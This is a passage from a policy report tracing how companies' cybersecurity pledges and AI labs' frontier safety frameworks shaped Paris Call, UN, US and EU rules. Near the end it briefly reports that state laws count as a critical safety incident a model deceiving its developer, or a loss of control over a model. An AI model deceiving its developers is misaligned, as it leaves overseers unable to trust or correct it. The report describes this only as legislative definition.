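Siemens and its partners focused on the conduct of companies and did not address attacks by states. They signed their charter at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of politicians and officials. Smart Buildings Magazine's *Charter for cyber security signed* lists the partners as Airbus, Allianz, Daimler, IBM, the chipmaker NXP, the certification company SGS, Deutsche Telekom and the conference. Canada's foreign minister welcomed the charter, and an EU commissioner witnessed the signing.

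The Charter of Trust soon had 16 members. The list in Control Global's *Siemens, partners strive for security* includes Cisco and Dell, which had also signed the Tech Accord. It does not include Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple or any Chinese or Russian company. Two years after the signing, the Charter had 17 members, according to Siemens' *Charter of Trust partners decide on further measures for more cybersecurity*.

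The charter's ten principles include making someone senior responsible for security, protecting the supply chain, teaching cybersecurity, certifying critical infrastructure and creating a regulatory framework. Members openly wanted binding rules, which would have applied to their competitors too.

Charter of Trust members also found a way to enforce one of the principles without waiting for a law. In February 2019, they announced baseline security requirements for suppliers, such as regular training for employees, according to Atos' *The Charter of Trust takes a major step forward to advance cybersecurity*. Buyers can apply this standard set of requirements instead of negotiating security terms in every contract, as the Charter of Trust's *Delivering on our commitments* (2019) explains. *Case study 5*, from the German industry association ZVEI, reports that Siemens began adding such terms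 to all its purchasing contracts and qualifying 300 pilot suppliers, with help towards external certification.

A supplier that breaks a contract can lose a large customer, which is a heavier penalty than any in the Tech Accord. But this works only because the charter's members are powerful buyers, and nobody puts similar pressure on them. Some of what they report as progress also predates the charter. In its slides *Charter of Trust*, Siemens counts a cybersecurity unit it set up in January 2018, a month before the signing, as fulfilling the first principle.

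### A commission with state and company funders

Governments and companies also jointly funded a group of experts, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, to draft norms. According to the commission's final report, *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), a think tank in The Hague brought together the first funders, Microsoft, the Dutch foreign ministry and the non-profit Internet Society. The commission started work in February 2017, the same month Smith proposed the Digital Geneva Convention. The French foreign ministry and Singapore's cybersecurity agency also became partners.

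The 28 commissioners came from 16 countries and included former officials, academics and internet engineers. Two were from China and one was from Russia. Scott Charney, lead author of Microsoft's 2016 paper on norms, was also a commissioner. Martha Finnemore, who had helped develop the theory of how norms spread, was an adviser. The commission also invited public comments and received them from the Tech Accord and Israel's national cyber directorate, among others.

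The commission published eight norms between November 2017 and November 2018. Several apply to companies as well as states. For instance, developers of important products should take reasonable steps to keep them free of serious flaws, and private parties should not conduct offensive operations.

Microsoft helped fund the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, but the commission's proposals partly differed from the company's. Microsoft wanted states to stop planting flaws in commercial products. The commission objected to tampering only where it might substantially harm the stability of cyberspace, and said a state could still intercept and alter a limited number of devices for espionage or a criminal investigation. The commission was closer to Microsoft on vulnerabilities. It wanted every state to have a transparent procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, with disclosure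 as the default.

The commission's best-known norm protects the public core of the internet. In November 2017, the commission declared that neither states nor anyone else should "conduct or knowingly allow" activity that intentionally and substantially damages the core's general availability or integrity. It credits the Dutch researcher Broeders, who published a book on the idea in 2015, as an early proponent.

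The commission used "public core" to mean the systems that direct internet traffic, the domain name system, the cryptography that lets users and machines prove who they are, and the cables and other transmission media. It also included data centres and software that large parts of the public use, which extended the protection to products of Microsoft and Google, which both backed the commission. The commission defined damage to "general availability" as a substantial effect on the general population, so a state could support the norm and still carry out smaller operations.

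### What the Paris Call contains

Macron launched the Paris Call on 12 November 2018 at a UN-sponsored meeting on internet governance in Paris. According to Fortune (2018), an official in his office said that private players managed the internet but that it was "not governed", and that with half of humanity online it needed to be organised in new ways.

France issued the Paris Call and recruited other governments. Microsoft worked with France on the text, signed it and promoted it. It is unclear how much Microsoft wrote, because the published text does not name its drafters. Other outsiders also contributed; the non-profit ICT4Peace, for example, said it had "provided inputs to its preparation".

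The wording of the French Foreign Ministry's *Paris Call* gives more clues. The Call contains nine aims, now generally known as its principles. The table lists each one beside texts published earlier or in the same month.

| Principle of the Paris Call | Similar texts |
|---|---|
| Prevent and recover from attacks that seriously harm people or critical infrastructure | UN norms (2015); Microsoft (2014 and 2017) |
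| Prevent intentional and substantial damage to the public core of the internet | Global Commission (2017) |
| Become better at preventing foreign cyber interference in elections | Global Commission (May 2018); partly Microsoft (2017) |
| Prevent theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage | US–China agreement and G20 (2015); Microsoft (2017) |
| Find ways to stop malicious tools from spreading | UN norms (2015); Microsoft (2014) |
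| Make digital products more secure throughout their life and supply chain | UN norms (2015); Charter of Trust and Tech Accord (2018) |
| Support better "cyber hygiene", meaning basic protective measures | Global Commission (November 2018) |
| Take steps to stop companies and other private parties from hacking back at attackers | Global Commission (November 2018) |
| Promote international norms and confidence-building measures | UN reports |

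None of the Paris Call's nine principles appears only in Microsoft's papers, and the Global Commission is a likelier source for several. ICANN's *Meeting with Global Commission on Stability of Cyberspace* (2019), a briefing from the body that coordinates internet domain names, reports that the Paris Call includes five of the commission's eight norms. The Paris Call also uses the distinctive phrase "public core", which the commission had used a year earlier. The French foreign ministry and Microsoft were both partners of the commission, so some of Microsoft's influence on the Paris Call may have come through it.

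The Paris Call omits Microsoft's most demanding ideas. Its signatories do not promise to restrain their development of cyber weapons or limit their offensive operations, and it creates no body to identify attackers. Signatories agree that anyone can help by encouraging responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities, but the text does not cover vulnerabilities that governments keep for themselves.

Signatories also commit to very little on the subjects that remain. The Global Commission said that states should not damage the public core. Signatories of the Paris Call affirm their "willingness to work together" to prevent such damage. A state that attacked the core would clearly violate the commission's norm, but could answer a complaint under the Paris Call by pointing to its cooperation on something else.

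The Paris Call improved on Microsoft's treaty in one respect. Lawyers had complained that Smith portrayed cyberspace as unregulated. The Call's signatories reaffirm that existing international law applies online, including the UN Charter and the law of war, and describe the UN's voluntary norms as part of the foundation for peace in cyberspace. A government could therefore sign without suggesting that existing rules had a gap.

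### Who signed, and on what terms

On the day the Paris Call launched, Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* (2018) reported 370 signatories, including 51 governments. All 28 EU members and 27 of the 29 NATO members had signed. The Council of Europe's *Paris Call on Cyberspace* gives lower figures for non-state supporters, with about 90 non-profit and academic bodies and 130 companies and business groups. The United States, Russia and China had not signed.

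The Paris Call website's *For trust and security in cyberspace* (2021) gives the latest official count of supporters as 81 states, 36 local governments and other public authorities, 390 civil society organisations and 706 companies. Most of the state support came early. EU Reporter's *#Huawei joins #ParisCall for trust and security in #Cyberspace* put the number of states at 67 when the Chinese company Huawei joined.

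Those 81 states are about 42 percent of the UN's membership, more than the third that Finnemore and Sikkink considered necessary for a cascade. Yet other states did not rush to sign. One possible reason is that signing required so little of governments that it put hardly any pressure on the rest. Another is that some of the states whose conduct mattered most did not sign. Huawei's signature showed that a company could join without its government, but did not commit China to anything.

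The text itself was an obstacle for Russia and China. Both had reportedly rejected wording on the law of war at the UN in 2017, and both have stayed out of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Paris Call's signatories describe as "a key tool". The wording mattered less in the American refusal. According to ZDNet's *VP Harris announces US support for international cybersecurity partnership in Paris*, the Trump administration criticised the Paris Call because Russia and China were not part of it.

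The United States changed its position and backed the Paris Call in November 2021, when Vice President Kamala Harris visited Paris. The EU joined as an institution the same week. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces Initiatives on Space and Cybersecurity* (2021) described the Paris Call as "a voluntary commitment". Price (2021), in *The United States Supports the Paris Call for Trust and Security*, set out the State Department's conditions. Developing norms of responsible state behaviour was "uniquely the role and responsibility of states", and the United States would interpret the Paris Call's "broadly framed language" accordingly, so its support did not change American policy.

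The United States thus endorsed a text that companies had helped to promote while denying that companies had any right to write norms for states. Price instead urged companies to take seriously their own commitment to make products more secure. Nextgov's *US, EU Join French President's Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2021) noted that Russia and China had still not joined.

### How the public core reached EU and UN texts

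Of the nine principles, the public core is the easiest to trace into later official texts because the norms the UN accepted in 2015 did not mention it. Those norms already covered critical infrastructure, supply chains and malicious tools, so the Paris Call need not be the reason these subjects appear in later UN reports.

The EU used the phrase in its *Cybersecurity Act* of 2019. The EastWest Institute's *European Union Embeds Protection of the Public Core of the Internet* reports that the act describes the public core as a global public good and makes the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, responsible for helping member states with policies that keep the core available and intact. The EU adopted the concept in a milder form, since the Global Commission had wanted to stop states from damaging the core, while the act has an agency advise them on how to protect it.

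The Paris Call may have helped, but the idea could have reached the EU without it, because the Netherlands, an EU member, had funded the Global Commission from the beginning. The phrase's place in EU law is also uncertain now, since the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) proposes to repeal and replace the 2019 act.

The UN partly adopted the norm. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Statement on the interpretation of the norm on non-interference* (2021) says that the Paris Call and the EU act "fully integrated" the concept, but that the two UN reports of 2021 endorsed only "fundamental components" of the norm. This is the commission's own assessment, and it had an interest in claiming success. Even so, the UN result matters more than the signatures on the Paris Call in one respect, because Russia, China and the United States all took part in the UN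 negotiations and any of them could have blocked the reports.

This success is better documented than any achieved by Microsoft's six norms, and the idea came from an academic, Broeders. Microsoft contributed by helping to pay for the commission that took up the idea, and then by supporting the French text that repeated it.

### What French sponsorship added and cost

France brought 51 governments into the Paris Call on its first day, which no company pledge had done. France's backing probably attracted companies too. More than four times as many companies have signed the Paris Call as belong to the Tech Accord, although signing it also commits them to less.

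French sponsorship weakened the wording of the Paris Call, especially on attacks by governments themselves. It is less clear that it also prevented enforcement. Matsakis, reporting on the launch for *Wired*, wrote that the Paris Call "ultimately lacks teeth", and its only provision for follow-up was an agreement to meet again in Paris and Berlin in 2019. But the Tech Accord, which needed no government's consent, has no enforcement either. Siemens could enforce supplier rules because it could take its business elsewhere, but neither France nor Microsoft had similar power over the states that signed.

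The Global Commission completed its mandate in 2019, but the other three initiatives have continued. According to Siemens, its head of cybersecurity was still chairing the Charter of Trust in 2026. The Paris Peace Forum, the non-profit conference that hosts the Paris Call, has turned to AI. Its *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025), released at that February's AI summit in Paris, examines what AI governance can learn from cyber policy. In July 2026, the Forum started a network of governments, companies and researchers to collect evidence on AI-related cyber threats, "building on the spirit of the Paris Call" (Paris Peace Forum, 2026).

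Companies also keep making new pledges. In February 2026, fifteen of them launched the Trusted Tech Alliance (2026) in Munich with shared principles on transparency, security and data protection. OpenAI later organised an open letter on cyber defence. Nearly 130 organisations signed it, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*. AI companies have made separate voluntary commitments about the safety of their own models.

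The Tech Accord has also taken part in the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France lead and which aims to curb the misuse of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025, the two countries launched a voluntary code of practice for states. Before the launch, the Tech Accord had recommended that states review the work of their oversight bodies, make sure these bodies are independent and impartial, and develop a standard reporting format for sharing information with each other. A year after the launch, it cited a Ukrainian study that found little evidence that any of the states behind the code had changed how they handled such tools. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven of those states, including France.

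## Where states shut companies out and where they enacted company proposals

France invited companies to sign the Paris Call alongside governments. Any one state could keep a company out of the UN negotiations on state conduct in cyberspace, and in 2022 a state blocked Microsoft. In 2018, the US Congress passed a law on police access to data held abroad that closely resembled a proposal from Google. Companies could attend the talks on the UN's cybercrime treaty but disliked the result.

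### How one state could exclude a company

The second OEWG first met in December 2021, before states had agreed how outsiders could take part. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* recounts that the Cybersecurity Tech Accord and more than 150 other signatories, including 44 governments, had already sent the chair a letter. They asked the OEWG to admit groups that had no existing UN status, to be open about objections, and to give everyone else a regular way to comment.

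UNODA's *Open-ended Working Group* sets out the attendance rules that states agreed in April 2022. Non-profit organisations with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council only had to tell the secretariat that they wished to attend. All other applicants, including companies, came in on a "non-objection basis", so an objection from any member state kept them out. The objecting state had to inform the chair but did not have to give a reason. The chair would share what he knew with any member state that asked, but the rules did not provide for a vote or an appeal.

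Accreditation only allowed an organisation to attend formal meetings, speak in a session set aside for outsiders and have its written comments posted online. Negotiation and decisions remained "exclusive prerogatives" of states.

Even so, states turned away 32 of the 86 applicants. CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns* names Microsoft and the World Economic Forum among them. States also excluded the Tech Accord, which then represented about 150 companies, and FIRST, an association of teams that respond to cyberattacks. Alexandra Paulus, whose Berlin think tank was also turned away, said in SC Media's *Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group* that Russia and Ukraine had made most of the objections. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine four months earlier, mainly opposed American and other Western organisations, while Ukraine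 opposed organisations based in Russia or aligned with it.

Four of the 11 UN norms of 2015 concern critical infrastructure or emergency response teams, and the excluded groups told the chair that states could hardly discuss these subjects well without the people who do the work. Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, arguing for caution, told SC Media that companies do not represent the will of citizens as governments do, although any agreement would need companies' support to be effective. His argument is a good reason to deny companies a vote, but a weaker reason to stop them from listening and commenting, which was all that accreditation allowed.

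### What Microsoft could still do

Microsoft could also reach the negotiators through governments, since a government that agreed with its proposals could present them as its own. Around 2020, Australia's foreign ministry asked for outside advice on the two UN groups then at work, and Microsoft sent a long reply. It wanted Australia to support making the 2015 norms legally binding and adding three principles from the Paris Call, on elections, intellectual property and the public core of the internet. It also recommended all eight norms of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which it had helped to fund.

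Microsoft also has an office in New York for its dealings with the UN. During the OEWG's last session, in July 2025, Microsoft and RUSI, a British defence think tank, co-hosted a lunchtime event there on holding states responsible for attacks on critical infrastructure. Microsoft also helps pay for research on the talks. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) lists the company and four European governments as supporters of the UNIDIR programme that produced the study.

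Accreditation would probably not have won Microsoft its main demand, a binding treaty. Dominioni and Persi Paoli found that states reaffirmed the existing voluntary norms but disagreed about whether to write new ones or make any of them binding. Most countries see no need for a new binding instrument, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. Western governments, which wanted companies in the talks, generally shared this view. Microsoft was closer to Russia, which has long wanted a treaty, although the two would have wanted very different rules in it.

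### Access to the permanent UN forum

In July 2025, states agreed to replace the OEWG with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, and argued again about who could attend. Canada and Chile proposed that states decide by majority vote when talks failed to resolve an objection to someone's attendance. The Berlin think tank interface counted 41 states in favor of the proposal, but negotiators dropped it.

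Under the rules published by UNODA, a single state's objection can still keep an organisation out. The chair now tells all member states about the objection and can spend up to three months trying to resolve it. States may then discuss the matter in the plenary, the main annual meeting, but admitting the organisation requires consensus, which the objecting state can block. Accreditation lasts for a five-year cycle.

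States applied these rules for the first time in 2026 and excluded more organisations than before. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 50 of 92 applicants were not admitted and that Russia alone objected to 43. Hakmeh and Kaspar both work for organisations on the list, but several governments gave the same figures at the plenary in July. The EU counted only 70 applicants, which would make the share excluded higher. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, consulted all eight objecting states but could not get any more organisations admitted.

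Russia gave its reasons at that plenary. It accused the organisations of "unfounded political attribution of computer attacks" or of propaganda against particular countries, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Poland replied that the University of Łódź's centre for cyber law, which Russia had blocked, did neither. Russia's criterion would also exclude much of the security industry, because companies that investigate attacks often publish whom they hold responsible. Microsoft had wanted an international body to make such attributions.

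The EU used its own veto against Positive Technologies, a Russian security company. Estonia said that the company served the FSB, a Russian security service that the EU blames for cyberattacks, and that the EU had sanctioned the company's parent group in 2023. The EU published its reasons and objected to only one organisation, so it was more restrained than Russia. Still, the company's links to its home state were enough to exclude it.

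The United States said it hadn't objected to anyone. Its delegate also told the meeting that "private, Western companies" had created cyberspace and that they championed freedom of expression. This defence probably didn't help American companies that want Russia or China to regard them as neutral technical advisers.

Microsoft and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord both signed Global Partners Digital's protest, the *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). The signatories accepted that states had a right to object but complained that Russia's use of it amounted to a general bar on stakeholder participation. The Tech Accord's *Year 8 Report* criticised the consensus rule itself and predicted that it would produce agreements only as strong as the least willing state would accept.

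Companies may have better access to the mechanism's two thematic groups, which meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. One deals with threats to critical infrastructure and the other with helping countries build their defences. Canada, Britain and many others maintain that these are informal meetings, open to organisations without accreditation. Iran, Cuba and China want the plenary's rules to apply. China argued that looser rules would reduce the groups to a workshop whose conclusions states need not take seriously. Companies can also submit written comments and attend the chair's consultations, and their experts can brief the groups if a state nominates them. Hakmeh and Kaspar value these channels but point out that comments have less effect once a text has taken shape.

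Small states may lose more from the vetoes than Microsoft does. The United States can consult Microsoft whenever it likes, but New Zealand told the plenary that it did not always have ready access to foreign specialists. Kiribati said that it had built its cyber defences with outside partners because it had few experts of its own. Kiribati's delegate said that an objection was meant "to open a conversation, not to quietly close a door".

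### The cybercrime treaty: access without much success

The UN Convention against Cybercrime came out of a separate process that Russia also started. In 2019, the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin work on a treaty, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. The United States and the EU voted against. The negotiating committee could decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, and it let outside organisations attend. The Tech Accord, the coalition that a veto had kept out of the OEWG, could therefore send a delegation, led by Nick Ashton-Hart, to argue its case.

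The convention requires its members to outlaw a list of offences and to give their police the power to preserve, search, seize and intercept electronic data. Members must also help each other collect electronic evidence. This duty extends beyond hacking to any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Companies hold much of that evidence, so the rules on access to data would affect them directly.

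The companies fared best on the list of offences. The Tech Accord had objected to broad criminal provisions that authoritarian governments could abuse. Russia, China, Iran and India wanted more offences, including for speech that officials considered extremist or a threat to national security. The final text leaves these out and covers hacking and a few other crimes, such as online fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material. According to Just Security, a coalition of democratic countries largely determined this outcome. Those governments had their own reasons to resist speech offences, so the result is weak evidence of industry influence.

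The companies mostly lost on access to data. They considered the treaty's scope too broad, but states kept the duty to share evidence of any serious crime. Ashton-Hart told Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, that the treaty was "really a secret data access system". The treaty does require members to be able to make a service provider keep an interception confidential, although the older Budapest Convention contains a similar rule. A state can refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, but the treaty does not give companies an equivalent right.

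The Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* reports the International Chamber of Commerce's warning that governments could force people with the necessary knowledge "to break or circumvent security systems". The convention's final text does let authorities order anyone who knows how a system works, or how its data are protected, to provide the information needed to search it, subject only to what is "reasonable".

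Industry also wanted protection for ethical hackers, who break into systems to find flaws before criminals do. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, warned that without it companies might cut the rewards they pay for finding flaws. States partly granted this request. The convention recognises the work of security researchers in a passage on prevention, subject to each country's law, but does not require countries to exempt them from prosecution.

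Human rights safeguards were weakened but not removed. The Atlantic Council credits Australia, Canada, Colombia, Iceland, the EU, Mexico and others, which refused further cuts. Companies and campaigners had asked for stronger safeguards, but it was governments that had to oppose the cuts in the negotiations.

The General Assembly adopted the UN cybercrime convention on 24 December 2024 (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo 2025, *From Budapest to Hanoi*), and more than 70 states signed it in Hanoi the following October. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp 2026) counts 96 signatures as of 4 December 2026, but only three of the 40 ratifications the convention needs to take effect. Australia, Canada, Britain and two-thirds of the EU's members have signed despite the industry's criticism, but the United States has not.

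Russia did not get what it wanted either. It plans to ratify the convention with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. It has another chance in January 2027, when states start talks on a supplementary protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that Russia has again proposed offences of extremism and wider electronic surveillance powers. China wants to punish people who deliberately use AI to spread false information. It would also make companies that provide advertising, payments or technical support potentially liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Meanwhile, states have failed to agree on how outside organisations may take part in the conference that will oversee the convention.

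### How Google's proposal became American law

Suppose British police are investigating a murder in London and the suspect uses Gmail. Until 2018, US law generally barred Google from giving the emails' contents to a foreign government. The police had to send a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty to the US Justice Department, which then had to obtain a warrant from an American judge. This could take ten months or more, according to Digital Watch.

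In June 2017, Google proposed that foreign police be allowed to send such requests directly to the company, provided their countries met standards on privacy, human rights and due process. The legal scholars Jennifer Daskal and Andrew Woods had already published a similar framework in 2015, and in July 2016 the Justice Department had sent Congress a draft law to permit an agreement of this kind with Britain.

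American investigators had a related problem with data stored abroad. In 2013, they served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails in a drugs case. Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin, arguing that an American warrant did not reach data in Ireland. It lost in the trial court but won on appeal in 2016. Other courts then ruled against Google in similar cases, which left companies unsure of their duties. The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018.

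By then, senators had introduced the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, which dealt with both problems. Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Oath, the owner of Yahoo, endorsed it in a joint letter on 6 February. Congress attached it to a large spending bill, which President Trump signed on 23 March. In April, the Supreme Court dismissed the Microsoft case because the new law had settled the dispute.

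When American investigators want data, the act works as follows:

1. For the contents of messages, they normally obtain a warrant from a judge.
2. The company must hand over any covered data that it controls, in whatever country it stores them.
3. The company has 14 days to challenge the demand if it reasonably believes that the customer is a foreigner living abroad and that complying could break the law of a partner country. A partner country is one that has an agreement with the United States under the act and offers companies a similar right of challenge.
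4. The judge weighs the interests of both countries, among other things, and may cancel or change the demand.

Foreign investigators depend on an agreement between the two governments. The US attorney general, with the agreement of the secretary of state, must certify that the partner country's law protects privacy and civil liberties. Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement. Once it is in force, a British request goes through these steps:

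1. The British authorities issue an order under British law. It must concern a serious crime, identify a specific person, account or device, and rest on credible facts. It may not target Americans or anyone in the United States.
2. A designated British authority checks that the order complies with the agreement and sends it directly to the company.
3. The company supplies the data without a review by an American judge or the Justice Department.
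4. If the company thinks the order improper, it can object to the British authority and then to the Justice Department, which can stop Britain from using the agreement for that order.

Google thus got direct requests and, at least on paper, human rights conditions. The companies also got a right to challenge some demands and a clause barring agreements from requiring them to be able to decrypt customers' data. They did not get a general rule that American police need a warrant for all stored messages, which Google and others had sought for years. The act also overrode Microsoft's argument in court that the data's location should limit an American warrant. Microsoft supported the act anyway, having long said that Congress should settle the question.

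Britain signed the first agreement in October 2019, and it took effect three years later. Australia signed in December 2021, and its agreement took effect in January 2024. Both countries passed laws to implement their agreements. An American statute had become a model for agreements between states, but two partners are far too few to show a general international norm.

Civil-society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, opposed the bill. They objected that the executive could choose partner countries without a vote in Congress, and that no court could review the choice. Foreign police could also intercept messages in real time on American soil under weaker standards than American police must meet. An order may not target Americans, but it can collect their messages to a foreign suspect, which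 the foreign government may in some circumstances pass to the US authorities. An independent body must oversee each order but need not approve it beforehand.

Supporters replied that the old system was so slow that foreign governments might force companies to store data locally, where police could get it with fewer safeguards. That fear was reasonable, but it does not answer the objection about Americans' messages. Companies with global networks also had a strong commercial interest in avoiding local storage.

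### Why the outcomes differed

Companies may have done so much better in Congress than at the UN for several reasons. Governments may already have wanted what the companies proposed, and one legislature could act alone. The companies also held something that governments needed, and the proposal did not restrain state power. The table compares the cases on these points.

| | Access to the UN cyber talks | Industry's requests on the cybercrime treaty | CLOUD Act |
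|---|---|---|---|
| Did governments already want it? | Many did, but a few objected | Democracies wanted some of it | The American and British governments did |
| Who could decide? | Any one state could refuse | Two-thirds of states, if consensus failed | Congress and the president |
| What did companies hold? | Technical expertise | Customers' data | Customers' data, which US law kept from foreign police |
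| Effect on state power | Little direct effect | Would have limited police powers | Extended police powers |

Prior government support explains much of the companies' success. The Justice Department asked for the British arrangement almost a year before Google published its framework, so Google was promoting an idea that two governments already favoured. At the cybercrime talks, too, industry succeeded mainly where a group of governments wanted the same thing. But the Justice Department's 2016 draft did not pass, and earlier bills that Microsoft had supported also stalled. Congress acted within seven weeks once the department and the companies backed the same text. Either side might have lost the approaching Supreme Court case, which gave both a reason to compromise. The companies' support may therefore have made the law easier to pass, even if they did not originate it.

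Having a single legislature made the process faster. In the OEWG, 44 governments could support better access and still fail, because others had to agree. But the need for agreement cannot be the whole explanation, since no single state had a veto over the cybercrime treaty and companies still lost on access to data. Congress also left out the general warrant rule the companies wanted, although it could have passed one just as easily.

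British police needed emails that companies held on American servers, and Britain could not easily get them without American consent. This gave the companies some leverage, but much of it came from the US law that stopped them from handing over the emails. In the cybercrime treaty, governments wanted the same kind of data and gave themselves more power to demand it. Technical expertise gave companies even less leverage in the OEWG. Russia, which raised the objections, evidently thought it could do without Microsoft's advice, though Kiribati may need it.

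The effect on state power explains the two cases about data well. The CLOUD Act gave police in several countries more access to data, while most of industry's requests on the treaty would have given them less. It explains the OEWG less well, because a company that attends a meeting and comments does not restrain anyone. Russia's complaint about attribution still suggests a connection, since a state that carries out cyberattacks has reason to exclude organisations that might identify it as the attacker. Ukraine's vetoes had more to do with the war.

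Governments tend to favour rules that give them power, so these cases do not show whether prior support or the effect on state power mattered more. A better test would be a company proposal that limited governments and that they did not already want. Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention largely fits, and no state formally proposed it. The CLOUD Act's clause on decryption is a partial exception, but it applies only to agreements made under the act, and Britain and Australia can still impose decryption duties under their own laws.

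## How AI companies' own safety rules entered government texts

AI companies began with rules for themselves, whereas Microsoft had asked governments to restrain their intelligence agencies and militaries, and governments mostly ignored or diluted its requests. Since 2023, several AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which tie specified safeguards to specified dangerous capabilities of their models. The European Union, California and New York later put the same idea into their own rules.

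### The first company frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first policy of its kind from an AI company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief could use them to run a copy.

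Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards models several generations away would need. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

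Anthropic hoped that competitors would introduce safety policies similar to its own and that these would become industry standards or inform laws.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would not release a model whose risk was above medium. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies decided for themselves where to set the danger levels and whether a model had reached them.

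### What governments kept, added and dropped

Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Governments announced the text, but all the promises in it came from companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories, three of them Chinese, and quotes the main clauses. Each company promised to set "thresholds at which severe risks" would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below those thresholds. The companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

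The EU went further with a binding law, the AI Act, which obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets "specified risk management criteria". Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories define tiers of risk by what a model can do and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

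California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they apply, including for models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar.

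| Text | Who sets the danger levels? | What if safeguards fall short? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (2023) | Anthropic | Do not train or deploy | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each company | Do not develop or deploy | None |
| EU code (2025) | Each company, using the code's criteria | Do not proceed | Through the AI Act |
| SB 53 (2025) | Each company | Follow its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
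| RAISE Act (2025) | Each company | Follow its own framework | Civil penalties |

Apart from penalties, governments mainly added a duty to report incidents. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sets out the clauses. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident "within 15 days" of discovering it, and New York "within seventy-two hours". Both shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Signatories of the EU code have two to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

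The two states define a critical safety incident in the same way. The definition covers death or injury resulting from the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

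Companies had done less about incident reporting themselves. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Google DeepMind's framework says only that it will "aim to share" information with the authorities if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. OpenAI has since come to support the reporting requirement that governments added. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants every state law to require incident reporting, a public safety framework and independent audits.

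California and New York dropped the most demanding part of the companies' original idea, that a developer must stop when its safeguards are inadequate. In those states, a developer has to stop only if its own framework requires it. The EU code keeps the duty not to proceed but lets the developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's supervision. Companies still write the thresholds in all three places, which gives them much more influence over the content of the rules than Microsoft had at the UN.

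### The White House and G7 promises

Governments had begun collecting promises from AI companies before Anthropic published its policy. In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarise the eight commitments:

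- test models for dangers, using both staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what models can do and where they fail
- study risks to society
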